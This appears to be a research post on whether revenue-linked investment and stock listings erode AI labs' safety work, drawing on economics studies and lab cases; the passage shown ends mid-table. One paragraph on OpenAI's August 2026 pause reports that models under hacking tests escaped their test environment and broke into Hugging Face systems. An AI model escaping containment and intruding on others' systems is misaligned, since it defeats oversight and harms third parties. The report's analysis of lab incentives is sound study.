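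Safer models may sell better, in which case a revenue target would reward safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies this possibility using an economic model with one AI provider and several competing companies that use its system. In one example, a travel agency's chatbot gives customers unqualified legal advice and damages the agency's reputation. Agencies will pay more for a model that makes fewer such mistakes, so the provider can profit from safety even if the mistakes don't damage its own reputation.

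Tsoy finds that competition generally leads the customer companies to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. But the provider may invest too little, because it pays for safety training before it bargains over fees, and its customers keep part of the benefit. His model covers only lower-impact errors, not catastrophic risks. It therefore supports the idea that a revenue target can encourage work on reliability and harmful answers, which customers notice. There is less reason to expect customers to pay for research on whether a future model might deceive its developers, especially if the current model works well.

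### What evidence could test

If this account is right, several patterns should appear in how labs behave:

- Labs that are slightly below a revenue target should release models earlier or cut testing shorter as the test date approaches. Labs well above or hopelessly below the target should not. The secrecy of the targets makes this hard to check.
- The effect should be strongest when a lab is short of cash and other investors are cautious. It should fade after a large fundraising round, even if the contract stays the same. Anthropic's May 2026 round provides a rough before-and-after comparison.
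- Revenue conditions should affect release dates more than capacity conditions do.
- Safety work that customers don't notice should lose staff and computing before work that makes products more reliable. Teams whose budgets managers can't easily change should lose less.
- A lab with a tranche at stake should change its behavior more than labs that face the same competition without one.

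## What studies of staged funding and stock listings in other industries found

Researchers have tested some of these predictions on start-ups, listed companies and coal mines. In the closest parallel to a lab near its revenue target, American companies had workplace injury rates 5% to 15% higher in periods when they only just met analysts' profit forecasts. One large study found that companies did less original research after listing on the stock market, while studies of accidents have reached conflicting conclusions about whether listing makes workplaces more dangerous. None of these studies measured how a revenue milestone affects safety work.

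### Revenue milestones are rare in venture capital

Kaplan and Stromberg (2003) collected the contracts for 213 investments in 119 start-ups from 14 venture capital firms. Investors held back part of the promised money in about 15% of the investments. Payment depended on a financial target in only 4.2% of all 213, or about nine. More often the company had to take some action, such as hiring a chief executive or winning the board's approval for a new business plan. A few contracts required clinical tests or a patent.

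Google's deal with Anthropic is unusual in its size, payment schedule and length. The median venture round promised $4.5m, and the median payment at closing was $3.6m, whereas Google paid a quarter of its $40bn at the start. When conditions in the venture contracts had a time limit, it was typically 12 to 18 months, while Google's offer runs for almost five years.

The contracts also relied less on explicit performance targets in industries with heavy research spending, where founders tended to earn their shares by staying with the company. Kaplan and Stromberg think this may be because results in such industries are a noisy measure of performance or because founders could game the targets, as the multitask model would predict. Noise is less of a problem at Anthropic because its sales are large and easy to count, but gaming could still be a problem.

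Venture investors have far more power over a start-up than Google has over Anthropic. Google's milestone lets it withhold money from Anthropic, but it has no votes, so it can't replace the people who run the company. Venture investors typically held about half the equity. They had a majority of the votes in 53% of rounds even if the company met all its targets, and in 69% if it missed them. Milestones were also more common where investors already controlled the votes and the board, so if start-ups with milestones neglected long-term research, it would be hard to tell whether the milestone or the investor's control was responsible.

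Kaplan and Stromberg built their sample by asking firms they already knew, so it was not random. Most of the rounds date from 1996 to early 1999. They did not try to measure how the companies performed, so their study shows how common milestones were but not what effects they had.

### Does paying in stages help companies?

In a random sample of 794 venture-backed firms, Gompers found that investors check on companies more often in industries that spend more on research. This shows where investors think staged funding is useful, but not whether it works.

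Tian (2011), in *The Causes and Consequences of Venture Capital Stage Financing*, found that staging made companies more likely to list their shares, improved their operating performance in the year they listed, and helped them survive afterwards. These effects appeared only in companies located far from their investors. The likely explanation is that staging substitutes for watching a company closely. If so, it should add little for Google and Amazon, which run much of Anthropic's computing and sell its models to their own customers. Tian also measured only commercial outcomes, and a company could do well on all of them while neglecting safety.

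Closer contact with investors can be good for research. In *The Impact of Venture Capital Monitoring*, Bernstein, Giroud and Townsend studied what happened when a new airline route cut the travel time between an investor and a start-up it had already funded. The new route probably had little to do with how promising the start-up was. Innovation and the chance of a successful sale or listing both increased. In a survey, almost 90% of venture capitalists said that direct flights led them to interact more with their companies.

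This is evidence against the general claim that investors' influence crowds out research. It is less informative about milestones, because an investor who visits and gives advice can consider work that a revenue figure doesn't reflect.

The clearest drawback of staged funding is that a company may run out of money too early. Parry's *Start-up Financing, Entry and Innovation* (2025) models the US venture market. In the model, staging limits what investors lose when founders hide a failure, but it can also force a start-up that depends on later funding to close prematurely. This risk is much greater for a start-up with one possible backer than for Anthropic, which has many.

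### A profit threshold in a lemonade-stand game

Laboratory experiments can separate the effect of a payment rule from other differences between companies. Ederer and Manso (2013), in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, had people run a computerised lemonade stand for 20 rounds. In each round the player chose a location, a price, a colour, and how much sugar and lemon to use.

Players began with a letter from the previous manager, who had sold only in the business district and described a recipe that worked well there. The best location was the school, but it needed a very different recipe, so a player who moved there would probably earn less at first. The researchers varied only how they paid players.

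| Payment rule | Players who ended in the best location |
|---|---|
| Fixed wage in every round | 60% |
| Half of profits from all 20 rounds | 40% |
| Half of profits from the last 10 rounds only | 80% |
| The same, but the game ends after round 10 if profits are below a threshold | 45% |
| The same threshold, with compensation if the game ends early | 65% |

Players did best when they lost nothing for early losses and were paid well for later profits. Requiring them to meet a profit threshold halfway through removed most of that advantage, even though successful players could still earn just as much. Players had to worry about early profits again, and the safe way to earn them was to follow the previous manager's recipe.

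The threshold is somewhat like a revenue milestone, and the compensation is like having other money available, so the results fit the prediction that a cash-rich lab will respond less to a milestone than a cash-poor one. But missing the threshold ended the game, while a lab that misses a milestone loses one payment and carries on, so the experiment probably exaggerates how strongly a frontier lab would react.

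The game measured whether people kept looking for a more profitable strategy, and no part of it corresponds to safety. Its results are relevant to some safety research that is speculative and pays off late, but they are equally relevant to speculative work on making models more capable. A milestone that discouraged both would have an unclear effect on risk.

A session took about an hour, and players earned $24 on average. The experiment has been influential for its size. Huang (2025), in *Replication of "Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?"*, planned to repeat it with at least 379 people in China and 144 in the United States. The study's registry entry still listed it as ongoing in March 2026.

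In a related study, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso compared 73 life scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private charity, with similarly accomplished scientists funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The comparison groups contained 393 winners of early-career prizes and 92 holders of an NIH award for highly promising projects. The charity tolerates early failure, whereas NIH grants, according to MIT News, last three to five years, have more specific aims and stop immediately if the agency does not renew them.

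The charity's scientists produced highly cited papers at a much higher rate, but the difference can't be attributed to the length of the funding alone. The charity chose whom to fund, and it may have spotted promise that earlier publications did not show. Its scientists also had more freedom over what to study.

### Research after a stock listing

Companies often list their shares just after a breakthrough, so their research may look worse afterwards even if listing has no effect. Bernstein (2015), in *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?*, dealt with this by comparing companies that listed with companies that filed to list and then withdrew.

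Companies that withdraw their plans to list may be weaker to begin with, so Bernstein also used a factor outside their control, the Nasdaq index's returns in the two months after a company files. When the index falls in that period, the company is more likely to withdraw, but the fall should have little other effect on the quality of its research over the next five years. As a check, he looked at Nasdaq returns outside this period and found that they did not predict later research.

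Listing led other inventors to cite a company's patents about 40% less often, but did not change the number of patents. Companies seem to have moved towards safer and more conventional projects. They also bought more technology from outside, and acquired patents made up almost a third of their portfolios in the five years after listing. The estimated fall in citations was 50% in an earlier draft (Bernstein 2011), so its exact size depends somewhat on the analysis.

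The study covered nearly 2,000 companies between 1985 and 2003. According to Andrews's (2013) account of it, inventors were also about 18% more likely to leave companies that listed. Among inventors who stayed, patent quality fell by 48%. One possible reason is that a listing makes early employees rich.

The finding about staff probably applies to AI labs better than the finding about patents. Safety researchers who joined a lab for its mission may also leave once they can sell their shares, taking knowledge that is hard to replace. *How Does Going Public Affect Employee Satisfaction?*, which draws on millions of Glassdoor reviews, found that employees became less satisfied after a listing, and that the decline came mainly from those who had joined before it. But OpenAI has let employees sell shares while it is still private, so part of this effect may occur before a listing or without one.

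Patents are a poor measure of safety research. Labs usually publish such work or keep it internal, and a method for detecting deception in a model could be valuable without producing a patent. A shift towards conventional projects could reduce some risks if it meant fewer attempts at radically new capabilities. But the shift would be harmful if managers dropped speculative research on controlling future models.

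Anthropic also differs from the companies Bernstein studied. His method measures the effect on companies whose listing depended on market conditions, whereas Anthropic had enough demand to raise its price above the planned range. Its founders' voting majority also gives them some protection from impatient shareholders. Bernstein found a much bigger drop in innovation at companies where the chief executive did not also chair the board and so was probably more exposed to investors. These differences suggest that the effect on Anthropic should be smaller than 40%, though how much smaller is unknown.

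### Injuries at companies that just meet their forecasts

A company's share price can fall sharply when its profits miss stock analysts' forecasts. *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017) gives the example of eBay, whose share price fell 22% when it missed a quarterly forecast by one cent per share. Managers who expect to fall slightly short therefore have a strong reason to raise profits slightly.

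Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, examined whether companies' efforts to meet earnings expectations make their workers less safe. They matched companies' financial results with injury records that the US workplace safety regulator collected from individual workplaces between 2002 and 2011. According to their article reposted by Metroforensics (2017), the sample covers 868 companies and 35,350 establishment-years (one workplace observed for one year).

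Injury and illness rates were higher at companies that met or just beat the forecast than at companies that missed it or beat it comfortably. The difference was 5% to 15% after controlling for other factors. For a factory that normally has 20 injuries a year, that means one to three more.

The milestone model predicts this pattern, with the most pressure on those close to the target. The study also found evidence of how this happens, because higher injury rates went together with heavier workloads and unusual cuts in spending that managers can postpone. At an AI lab, the equivalents would be hurried testing and a smaller budget for safety research.

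The evidence is still correlational. A surge in orders could raise workloads, injuries and profits together, although that would not obviously explain why so many companies landed right at the forecast. Caskey and Ozel also group companies by their actual results rather than by how close they expected to come to the forecast. A company that overworked its staff and still fell short counts as a miss, so the measured difference may be too small.

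A lab's bargaining power protects it less from analysts' forecasts than from milestones. It can negotiate a contract with Google or find another investor, but it can't negotiate what analysts expect. Since November, Anthropic has faced public forecasts every quarter in addition to Google's secret targets. Missing a forecast would not reduce its cash, but a lower share price would make employees' shares worth less and future fundraising more expensive. Because Anthropic has so much cash, the forecasts may now matter more than the remaining milestones.

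### Rare accidents and outside attention

In *Is Public Equity Deadly?*, Gilje and Wittry (2021) studied American coal mines bought by listed companies to test whether pressure from shareholders makes workplaces more dangerous. Safety got worse under listed owners, mainly in the mines where productivity rose most. In a summary for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, they write that the large increase in safety violations was concentrated in what appear to be tail risks, meaning accidents that are unlikely in any given year.

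This is probably the most worrying result for AI labs. A manager who neglects a rare danger will usually see higher output and no accident, so experience gives little warning. Many of the risks that labs' safety frameworks cover are of this kind. However, a violation is recorded only if an inspector finds it, so the increase might partly reflect stricter inspection of listed owners.

*Does Sunlight Kill Germs?* (2022) gives some support to that doubt. It reaches the opposite conclusion about listing, finding fewer workplace injuries at listed companies than at comparable private ones. Regulators were more likely to make extra inspections of listed companies and imposed larger penalties on them. The media also gave more attention to their safety problems, and when local newspapers closed, injuries rose more at listed companies than at private ones. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?*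 similarly finds lower injury rates at companies that more analysts follow. Analysts may therefore improve a company's safety overall by watching it, even if they also put pressure on it over profits.

Owners with strong financial incentives can also make workplaces safer. *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* finds that after private equity firms bought companies, injuries declined and inspections became less likely to result in citations for violations. Companies whose injury rates fell more were more likely to list their shares later. Violations carry fines, so the new owners had a direct financial reason to prevent them.

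These studies can all be right because they measure different dangers. Ordinary injuries happen often enough that newspapers, regulators and owners notice a bad record, but the coal mines got worse at preventing accidents that might not happen for years.

AI labs have both kinds of problem. A listing could well reduce the errors that customers and reporters notice, but it is less likely to help research on controlling future models, because outsiders can't easily judge whether a lab has done enough of it. Anthropic now has to publish its revenue every quarter, but US listing rules do not generally require it to disclose how much computing power its safety researchers get.

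## Evidence on release timing and research agendas inside AI labs

OpenAI gave safety testers only about a week for a major model in 2024, and days for another in 2025, when no known payment depended on an early release. Anthropic withheld its most capable model from general release in April 2026, weeks after signing a deal that tied much of Google's investment to revenue. Both companies' release decisions are more consistent with competition between labs than with funding conditions. The evidence on research agendas is less clear. OpenAI's safety researchers lost out when they asked for chips, but the people who described this blamed products and office politics and did not mention investors' contracts.

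### A week for GPT-4o, days for o3

OpenAI launched GPT-4o, a model that could hold spoken conversations, on 13 May 2024. In July, The Washington Post reported that the company had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into one week to meet a launch date chosen by its leaders. OpenAI replied that it hadn't cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff.

The Wall Street Journal later reported that executives wanted to launch before Google's developer conference, which opened on 14 May. Its sources said that a fuller analysis after the launch found the model more persuasive than OpenAI's internal standards allowed.

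OpenAI launched GPT-4o one day before a rival's biggest event, which suggests that competition influenced the timing. It also made the model available to people who paid nothing, which would have done little to help it meet a revenue target in the short run. OpenAI's main conditional funding at the time came from Microsoft. Semafor reported in November 2023 that Microsoft was paying its $10bn investment in instalments, much of it as cloud credit. Nobody has reported that an instalment depended on this launch, but the terms are not public.

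The 2025 case comes from a Financial Times investigation that April. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) reports that eight people told the newspaper that staff and outside groups had recently received just days to evaluate new models. Testers of GPT-4 had six months in 2023, and one current tester called the change "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. Short tests can miss dangerous capabilities that take longer to find. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that testers found some of that model's dangerous capabilities only two months into testing.

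OpenAI responded that it had automated more of its tests and struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation can save time, so OpenAI lost less testing than the fall from months to days implies. But the sources also said that the tests were less thorough and had fewer resources.

The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* identifies the model as o3 and reports that OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. SoftBank had agreed to its $40bn investment days before the story appeared, but the condition on that investment concerned OpenAI's legal form, not its models. This case therefore also points to competition, though the reports can't rule out that OpenAI felt a general need to justify the $300bn valuation it had just accepted.

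### Weak tests in 2026

No public report about a 2026 model describes a cut as large as those two. The closest case is about the quality of the evidence rather than the time allowed.

In February 2026, Anthropic had to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate AI research. It argued that the risk was very low because the model could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, found in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that this judgement rested mainly on an internal survey of 16 employees. Most of Anthropic's own autonomy tests had become too easy to be informative.

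Sixteen people is a small sample, and they work for the company that wanted to sell the model. The problem arose because Anthropic's models became too capable for the tests, not because the company shortened one. Good replacements take months to build, and pressure to release on schedule might have discouraged Anthropic from waiting for them, though METR's review doesn't establish that. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 before it signed the Google agreement in March, so the case supports neither explanation well.

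### Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not sell its newest model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public. About 40 organisations could use it for defensive cybersecurity under Project Glasswing. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* describes the model as especially good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In a 244-page technical report, its first for a model it was not releasing commercially, Anthropic attributes the decision to the model's "large increase in capabilities".

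The decision came in the middle of Anthropic's fundraising:

- In March, Anthropic signed its agreement with Google, which tied later money to trailing revenue.
- On 7 April, it restricted Mythos Preview.
- Later in April, it announced the Google and Amazon investments.
- On 28 May, it announced the $65bn Series H round.
- On 1 June, it confidentially filed to list its shares.
- On 2 June, it offered Mythos to about 150 more organisations.
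- On 12 June, the US government ordered it to suspend its two most powerful models.

The revenue condition was therefore already in a signed contract when Anthropic decided not to sell its best model widely. This is good evidence that a lab with a revenue condition will not always release whatever it can as soon as it can.

Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos is weaker evidence against the narrower prediction that performance conditions matter to labs close to their targets. Anthropic's sales were growing so fast that it probably expected to meet any such target easily. *What Anthropic's too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's annualized revenue had reached $30bn, after rising 58% in March alone. That month's growth was worth about $11bn a year, or $2.75bn over three months. If selling Mythos to everyone had raised total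 sales by 20%, holding it back for three months would have cost Anthropic about $1.5bn in revenue.

The true cost may have been lower still, because Anthropic was short of chips. Richard Whaling, a researcher at a cybersecurity start-up, told Nolan that he shared Anthropic's concerns about misuse but thought it probably lacked the computing power to offer a model as large as Mythos to everyone. Early estimates put the price of Mythos at about five times that of Claude Opus. If chips were the bottleneck, Anthropic could not have used the chips running Mythos to serve customers of its other models, and it would have gained much less than 20%.

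Holding the model back also had commercial advantages. Paulo Shakarian, a computer scientist at Syracuse University, called Project Glasswing great brand-building that would appeal to companies' security chiefs. Amazon and Microsoft, two of Anthropic's strategic investors, were partners in the project and could still use the model. But Anthropic agreed to cover the first $100m of participants' costs, and it gave up a chance to sell a product that, by Anthropic's own measurements, was well ahead of the competition.

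None of this shows that the safety reason was false. A company can have a good reason to be careful and also lose less money than usual by being careful. In the Mythos case, Anthropic accepted some loss of sales while conditional investment was at stake, but the case doesn't show how it would behave if it needed that investment.

#### How access widened

The June expansion came a day after Anthropic filed to list its shares. The timing might suggest that the company wanted to show investors a wider market, but it is weak evidence because companies plan both filings and expansions like this well in advance. Anthropic also had another reason to expand access. LeoDex's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos access to 150 orgs ahead of IPO filing* reports that the first partners had identified more than 10,000 critical vulnerabilities, and that Anthropic expected rivals to have similar models within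 six to twelve months. More defenders would need access before then.

Anthropic said it expected to offer models of this class to ordinary customers within weeks, once it had finished the safeguards. The government's order then interrupted that plan, and for a few weeks officials had more control over Anthropic's releases than any investor did. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, written while the models were still suspended, distinguishes the order from a pause under rules that a lab has accepted in advance.

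Anthropic later restored access for some US organisations with the government's approval, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*. It continued to limit Mythos models to vetted organisations. In November it released Fable 5.2 to everyone. Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, with strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic could therefore sell the model while restricting its most dangerous uses, so its restraint never required it to give up the market for long.

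### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

That summer, OpenAI showed restraint by stopping some training instead of withholding a finished model. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that the company halted reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training that rewards a model for desired results. OpenAI was preparing these models for release, so the pause could have delayed products. OpenAI also put its largest planned training run on hold.

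Two events prompted this. In July, OpenAI models being tested for hacking skills escaped their test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. On 7 August, tests of an unreleased model called Astra gave results so strong that OpenAI could not rule out a "critical" level of cyber risk under its own policy. The company used the two weeks to strengthen its research systems and attack them to find weaknesses.

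OpenAI also introduced monitoring that adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. The company said it would not pass this cost on to customers.

A breach and an alarming test result explain the timing of OpenAI's pause far better than secure funding does. The pause does fit the idea that labs find caution easier when their money is secure, since Amazon had finished paying its $50bn in July and OpenAI had no conditional payment from Amazon left to lose. But OpenAI paused weeks before it sought another $30bn from private investors, which could have hurt the fundraising or reassured investors who were worried about another breach. The case doesn't suggest that a funding condition or competition caused the pause, though competition might have pushed OpenAI to resume sooner, since Anthropic said it did not need to slow down.

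### The 20% promised to Superalignment

OpenAI created its Superalignment team in July 2023 to find ways to control AI systems smarter than all humans combined. It promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

The team never received anything close to the promised 20% of OpenAI's computing power, according to six people familiar with its work (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). The company allocated it much less in quarterly budgets, and senior managers routinely refused its requests for extra "flex" capacity between budgets. The team published some work, including experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one source told Kahn that the lack of computing power prevented more ambitious projects.

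Nobody told the team whether the promise meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the fourth year. It also covered only the computing that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If OpenAI's capacity tripled each year, as its spending on computing roughly has, then even on the most generous reading, OpenAI would have owed the team about 7% of its total capacity a year later and 2% after two years. The promise would have become easier to keep, but OpenAI disbanded the team in less than a year.

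OpenAI's original announcement of the pledge linked the 20% figure to the new team. In July 2024, Altman wrote that the company was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company. That would be a larger commitment if it meant 20% of current capacity, but it would also let OpenAI count routine product testing.

Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when the board removed Altman and then reinstated him. Ilya Sutskever, who co-led the team, had voted for the removal and never returned to work. Without him, the team had nobody with enough influence to argue for its share. Another source said the problem had existed from the beginning.

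Neither account involves an investor's condition. Managers had too few chips to meet every request, and the team's work brought in no revenue. The model of measured and unmeasured work predicts this result, but here it happened without any known payment for reaching a revenue target. Competition and scarce chips can apparently produce the same result. However, the terms of Microsoft's instalments were secret, so an investor's condition cannot be ruled out.

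### How Anthropic divided its computing in one week of July

AI labs rarely publish figures that would show whether safety research is declining relative to other work. Anthropic released one in September 2026, estimating that safety work used about 6% of the computing for its AI research and development between 13 and 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*.

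You's estimate of Anthropic's total spending on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter is nearly $10bn. If research took between a third and three-fifths of that, 6% of research spending would be roughly $200m to $360m for the quarter. Research took about three-fifths of computing in 2025, but serving customers has probably taken a larger share since. Because total spending has roughly quadrupled each year, safety's share could halve in a year while the amount spent on it doubled.

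The 6% figure is probably an underestimate. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic left out work that improves both safety and ability, as well as the computing behind its safety classifiers, which screen for dangerous requests or answers. Safety research also tends to need less computing than training a frontier model, so a small share of the chips may not mean a small share of the staff. The figure can't be compared directly with the 20% OpenAI once promised, because OpenAI's covered all the computing it had secured by a certain date, while Anthropic's covers only the computing used for research in one week.

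Press accounts of the same release agree on the 6% figure but differ on what a second figure, 12%, measures. EconoTimes reports it as the share of all research computing used by AI systems doing research, while IT之家 reports it as safety's share of that AI-driven work.

That week fell after the May funding round and before the November listing. Telling whether the funding changed the share would require figures from March or April, when Anthropic had less cash and the conditional money was relatively larger. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, reports the company's view that computing is among the AI research inputs that are easiest to verify. Anthropic also plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company and monitor such figures, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier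 labs*.

Comparable figures for other labs do not seem to exist. Epoch AI estimates how much computing power the five largest developers use for research and for answering customers' requests, but it does not try to measure safety research.

### What departing researchers blamed

Jan Leike, the other leader of Superalignment, resigned in May 2024. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Goldman (2024), citing Bloomberg, reports that the company then merged the team into its wider research efforts.

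Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike and wrote that the company needed to keep improving its safety work to match the stakes of each new model. They favoured rigorous testing of models in development over theoretical work on more powerful future ones. Kahn describes this as a change of emphasis. It fits the prediction that labs under commercial pressure will protect safety work that improves their current products more than they protect research on future models. Favouring testing is also a respectable scientific position, since researchers can learn more from a system they can test than from one that doesn't exist.

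Fortune (2024) lists eight other people who had left OpenAI, including a co-founder, John Schulman. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned in April, estimated that the number of staff working on the safety of AGI had fallen from about 30 to 16. But Schulman, who moved to Anthropic, wrote that a lack of support for safety research was not his reason for leaving, and that OpenAI's leaders had been very committed to investing in it. The number of departures therefore overstates how many people left in protest.

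Windows Central treats the 2025 reports of shorter testing as support for Leike's complaint. The reports support his claim that products were coming first, but they are more about the testing of finished models than the long-term research his team did.

In February 2026, Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic, where he had led a team researching safeguards. He wrote in a letter that employees constantly faced pressure to set aside what mattered most. The letter came days before Anthropic closed its $30bn funding round, but he did not connect the two. Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI the same week over its plan to show advertisements in ChatGPT. She argued in *The New York Times* that advertising would give the company a strong incentive to override its own rules. OpenAI says advertisers do not influence ChatGPT's answers.

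Hitzig's complaint is the closest of these to the worry about revenue conditions, because it concerns how a need for income might change a lab's behavior. But she was writing about a way of making money that a lab could adopt with or without a revenue target in an investor's contract.

Researchers who leave may not know what those contracts say, and may also have been reluctant to speak. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements allowed it to take back the shares of former employees who criticised it. Altman said that the company had never done this, that he had not known about the provision, and that OpenAI was changing the agreements. Sharma's and Hitzig's statements show that commercial pressure worried people inside the labs, but can't show which part of that pressure came from investors.

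### Testimony in *Musk v. OpenAI*

A trial can reveal messages and contracts that a company would not otherwise publish. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and was its largest early donor, sued OpenAI, Altman, Brockman and Microsoft, alleging that they had betrayed OpenAI's nonprofit mission. The case reached a jury in Oakland, California, in spring 2026.

In the most relevant testimony, former OpenAI employee Rosie Campbell described how Microsoft released a version of GPT-4 in India through Bing before OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, she said that the model did not pose a huge risk but that OpenAI needed to set strong precedents. Under questioning by OpenAI's lawyers, she agreed that, in her speculative opinion, OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of xAI,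 Musk's lab.

This is direct evidence that an investor weakened a lab's safety process. Microsoft could do so without withholding any money because it had the model and a product to put it in. The incident suggests that the cause was a strategic investor's commercial rights, and perhaps Microsoft's rivalry with Google in search, rather than a payment condition.

The court also heard that Musk wanted OpenAI to move faster, although he had given his money as donations, with no revenue target or shares attached. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, described a February 2018 meeting of about 50 to 60 employees. He testified that Musk seemed determined to pursue AGI aggressively because he feared another company would reach it first and might misuse it (The American Bazaar, 2026). Achiam objected to the rushed timeline.

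Other evidence about Microsoft's influence was thin. OpenAI's lawyers questioned Musk about a September 2020 post in which he called OpenAI "essentially captured by Microsoft". The Mendocino Voice reports that they wanted to show he had known enough to sue earlier. Musk said Altman had later reassured him. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that Musk had never contacted him to object that the company's investments broke any special commitments, according to Quartz (2026). Neither Musk nor Nadella was describing how Microsoft's money affected a release or a research budget.

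None of this testimony describes an investor offering or withholding a payment to speed up a model, but the trial was not a thorough search for such evidence. The Business Standard's *AI safety concerns overshadow Musk-OpenAI courtroom battle* reports that the judge warned lawyers not to turn the trial into a debate about AI safety. Much of the questioning of Altman was about his honesty, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). The dispute also centred on events long before the Amazon investment of 2026, so lawyers had little reason to ask about its milestones.

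### Labs that rely on a parent company

Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab get their money from large, profitable companies and do not have to meet an outside investor's milestone to receive it. If milestones were the main cause of hurried releases, these labs should be noticeably more patient.

Google had built conversational models before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 but had not released them widely, and its executives cited the risk to its reputation. In January 2023, The New York Times reported that Google planned to "recalibrate" the amount of risk it would accept and to create a faster route through its internal reviews. The company released its chatbot, Bard, that March.

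Bloomberg reported the next month that Google's head of AI governance had overruled a risk evaluation by members of her team, who said Bard was not ready. She responded that she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed the analysis to senior leaders, who approved a limited experimental release. Google became less cautious soon after a rival's product succeeded, although its source of funding had not changed.

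In March 2025, Google similarly released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, about three weeks before publishing its first safety report on the model. Google said that it had tested the model before release and regarded the first version as experimental. The delay does not show that any tests were missing, but it meant that people were using the model before outsiders could check the tests.

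The evidence on Meta is thinner and concerns its products more than its frontier models. NPR reported in May 2025 that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its reviews of privacy and social risks, which would let its teams release new features faster. Internal documents showed Meta was considering automated reviews in sensitive areas, including AI safety. Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and would still use human experts for new and complex problems.

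Ratings of safety practices don't favour the parent-funded labs either. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C− and Meta a D. These grades cover much more than release timing and partly reflect the institute's own priorities. They also can't isolate the effect of funding, because people who care about safety may have chosen to work at Anthropic.

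Alphabet and Meta also have shareholders, who can punish them for falling behind in AI. The comparison therefore shows how labs behave without milestones but still under financial pressure. Competition was enough to make Google hurry. Milestones might add to the pressure at other labs, but these cases don't suggest that milestones are necessary to create it.

### Asking rivals to slow down

The leaders of the two largest investor-funded labs now describe the problem mainly as one of coordination. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wanted AI companies to slow down voluntarily and governments to impose mandatory safety rules. That same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on leading developers to coordinate a slowdown. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying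 that the company will not slow the development of frontier models on its own.

Amodei's appeal to other developers suggests that he considers losing ground to rivals a bigger obstacle to slowing down than a revenue target. If a revenue target prevented Anthropic from slowing down, an agreement with OpenAI would not be enough, because Anthropic would also need Google to change the target. This is only modest evidence, because a company about to sell shares would find it awkward to blame its investors, and because Google is both an investor in Anthropic and one of its rivals.

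Some employees want to go further than a slowdown. Parekh summarises a 24 November Axios report, based on more than two dozen sources, that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe the companies could safely release their strongest internal models. These employees are debating whether to keep future models for internal use or stop training new ones.

A revenue condition would reward selling those models, so keeping one inside the lab would be another case of costly restraint. But the lab can still use that model to help build the next one, which Mowshowitz considers the core of Anthropic's business plan. A lab could therefore delay a release for years without slowing its research, and a safety policy that applied only to public releases would miss much of the risk.

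## Whether safety commitments weakened as the money grew

In February 2026, the same month it raised $30bn, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development unilaterally. In April 2025, about two weeks after SoftBank agreed to invest up to $40bn, OpenAI had given itself permission to relax its safeguards. Both changes weakened important promises, but both companies explained them by referring to their rivals rather than their investors. Google DeepMind, which gets its money from its parent company, also made its promises depend on what rivals do. Anthropic made its change before it signed the Google agreement that tied later investment to revenue.

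### Funding and policy changes since 2023

A safety framework is a lab's published policy on the tests and protections it requires before training or releasing a more dangerous model. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. Its revision dates come from the change log in *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and from Anthropic's online list of later versions.

| Date | Funding | Safety frameworks |
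|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Amazon announces its first investment in Anthropic | Anthropic publishes its first policy, with a promise to pause |
| October 2024 | OpenAI raises $6.6bn | Anthropic's version 2.0 makes testing rules more flexible |
| March and April 2025 | SoftBank agrees to invest up to $40bn in OpenAI | Anthropic's version 2.1 adds and splits danger thresholds; OpenAI adds a clause about rivals |
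| May 2025 | No new share sale by Anthropic | Anthropic's version 2.2 narrows a security standard |
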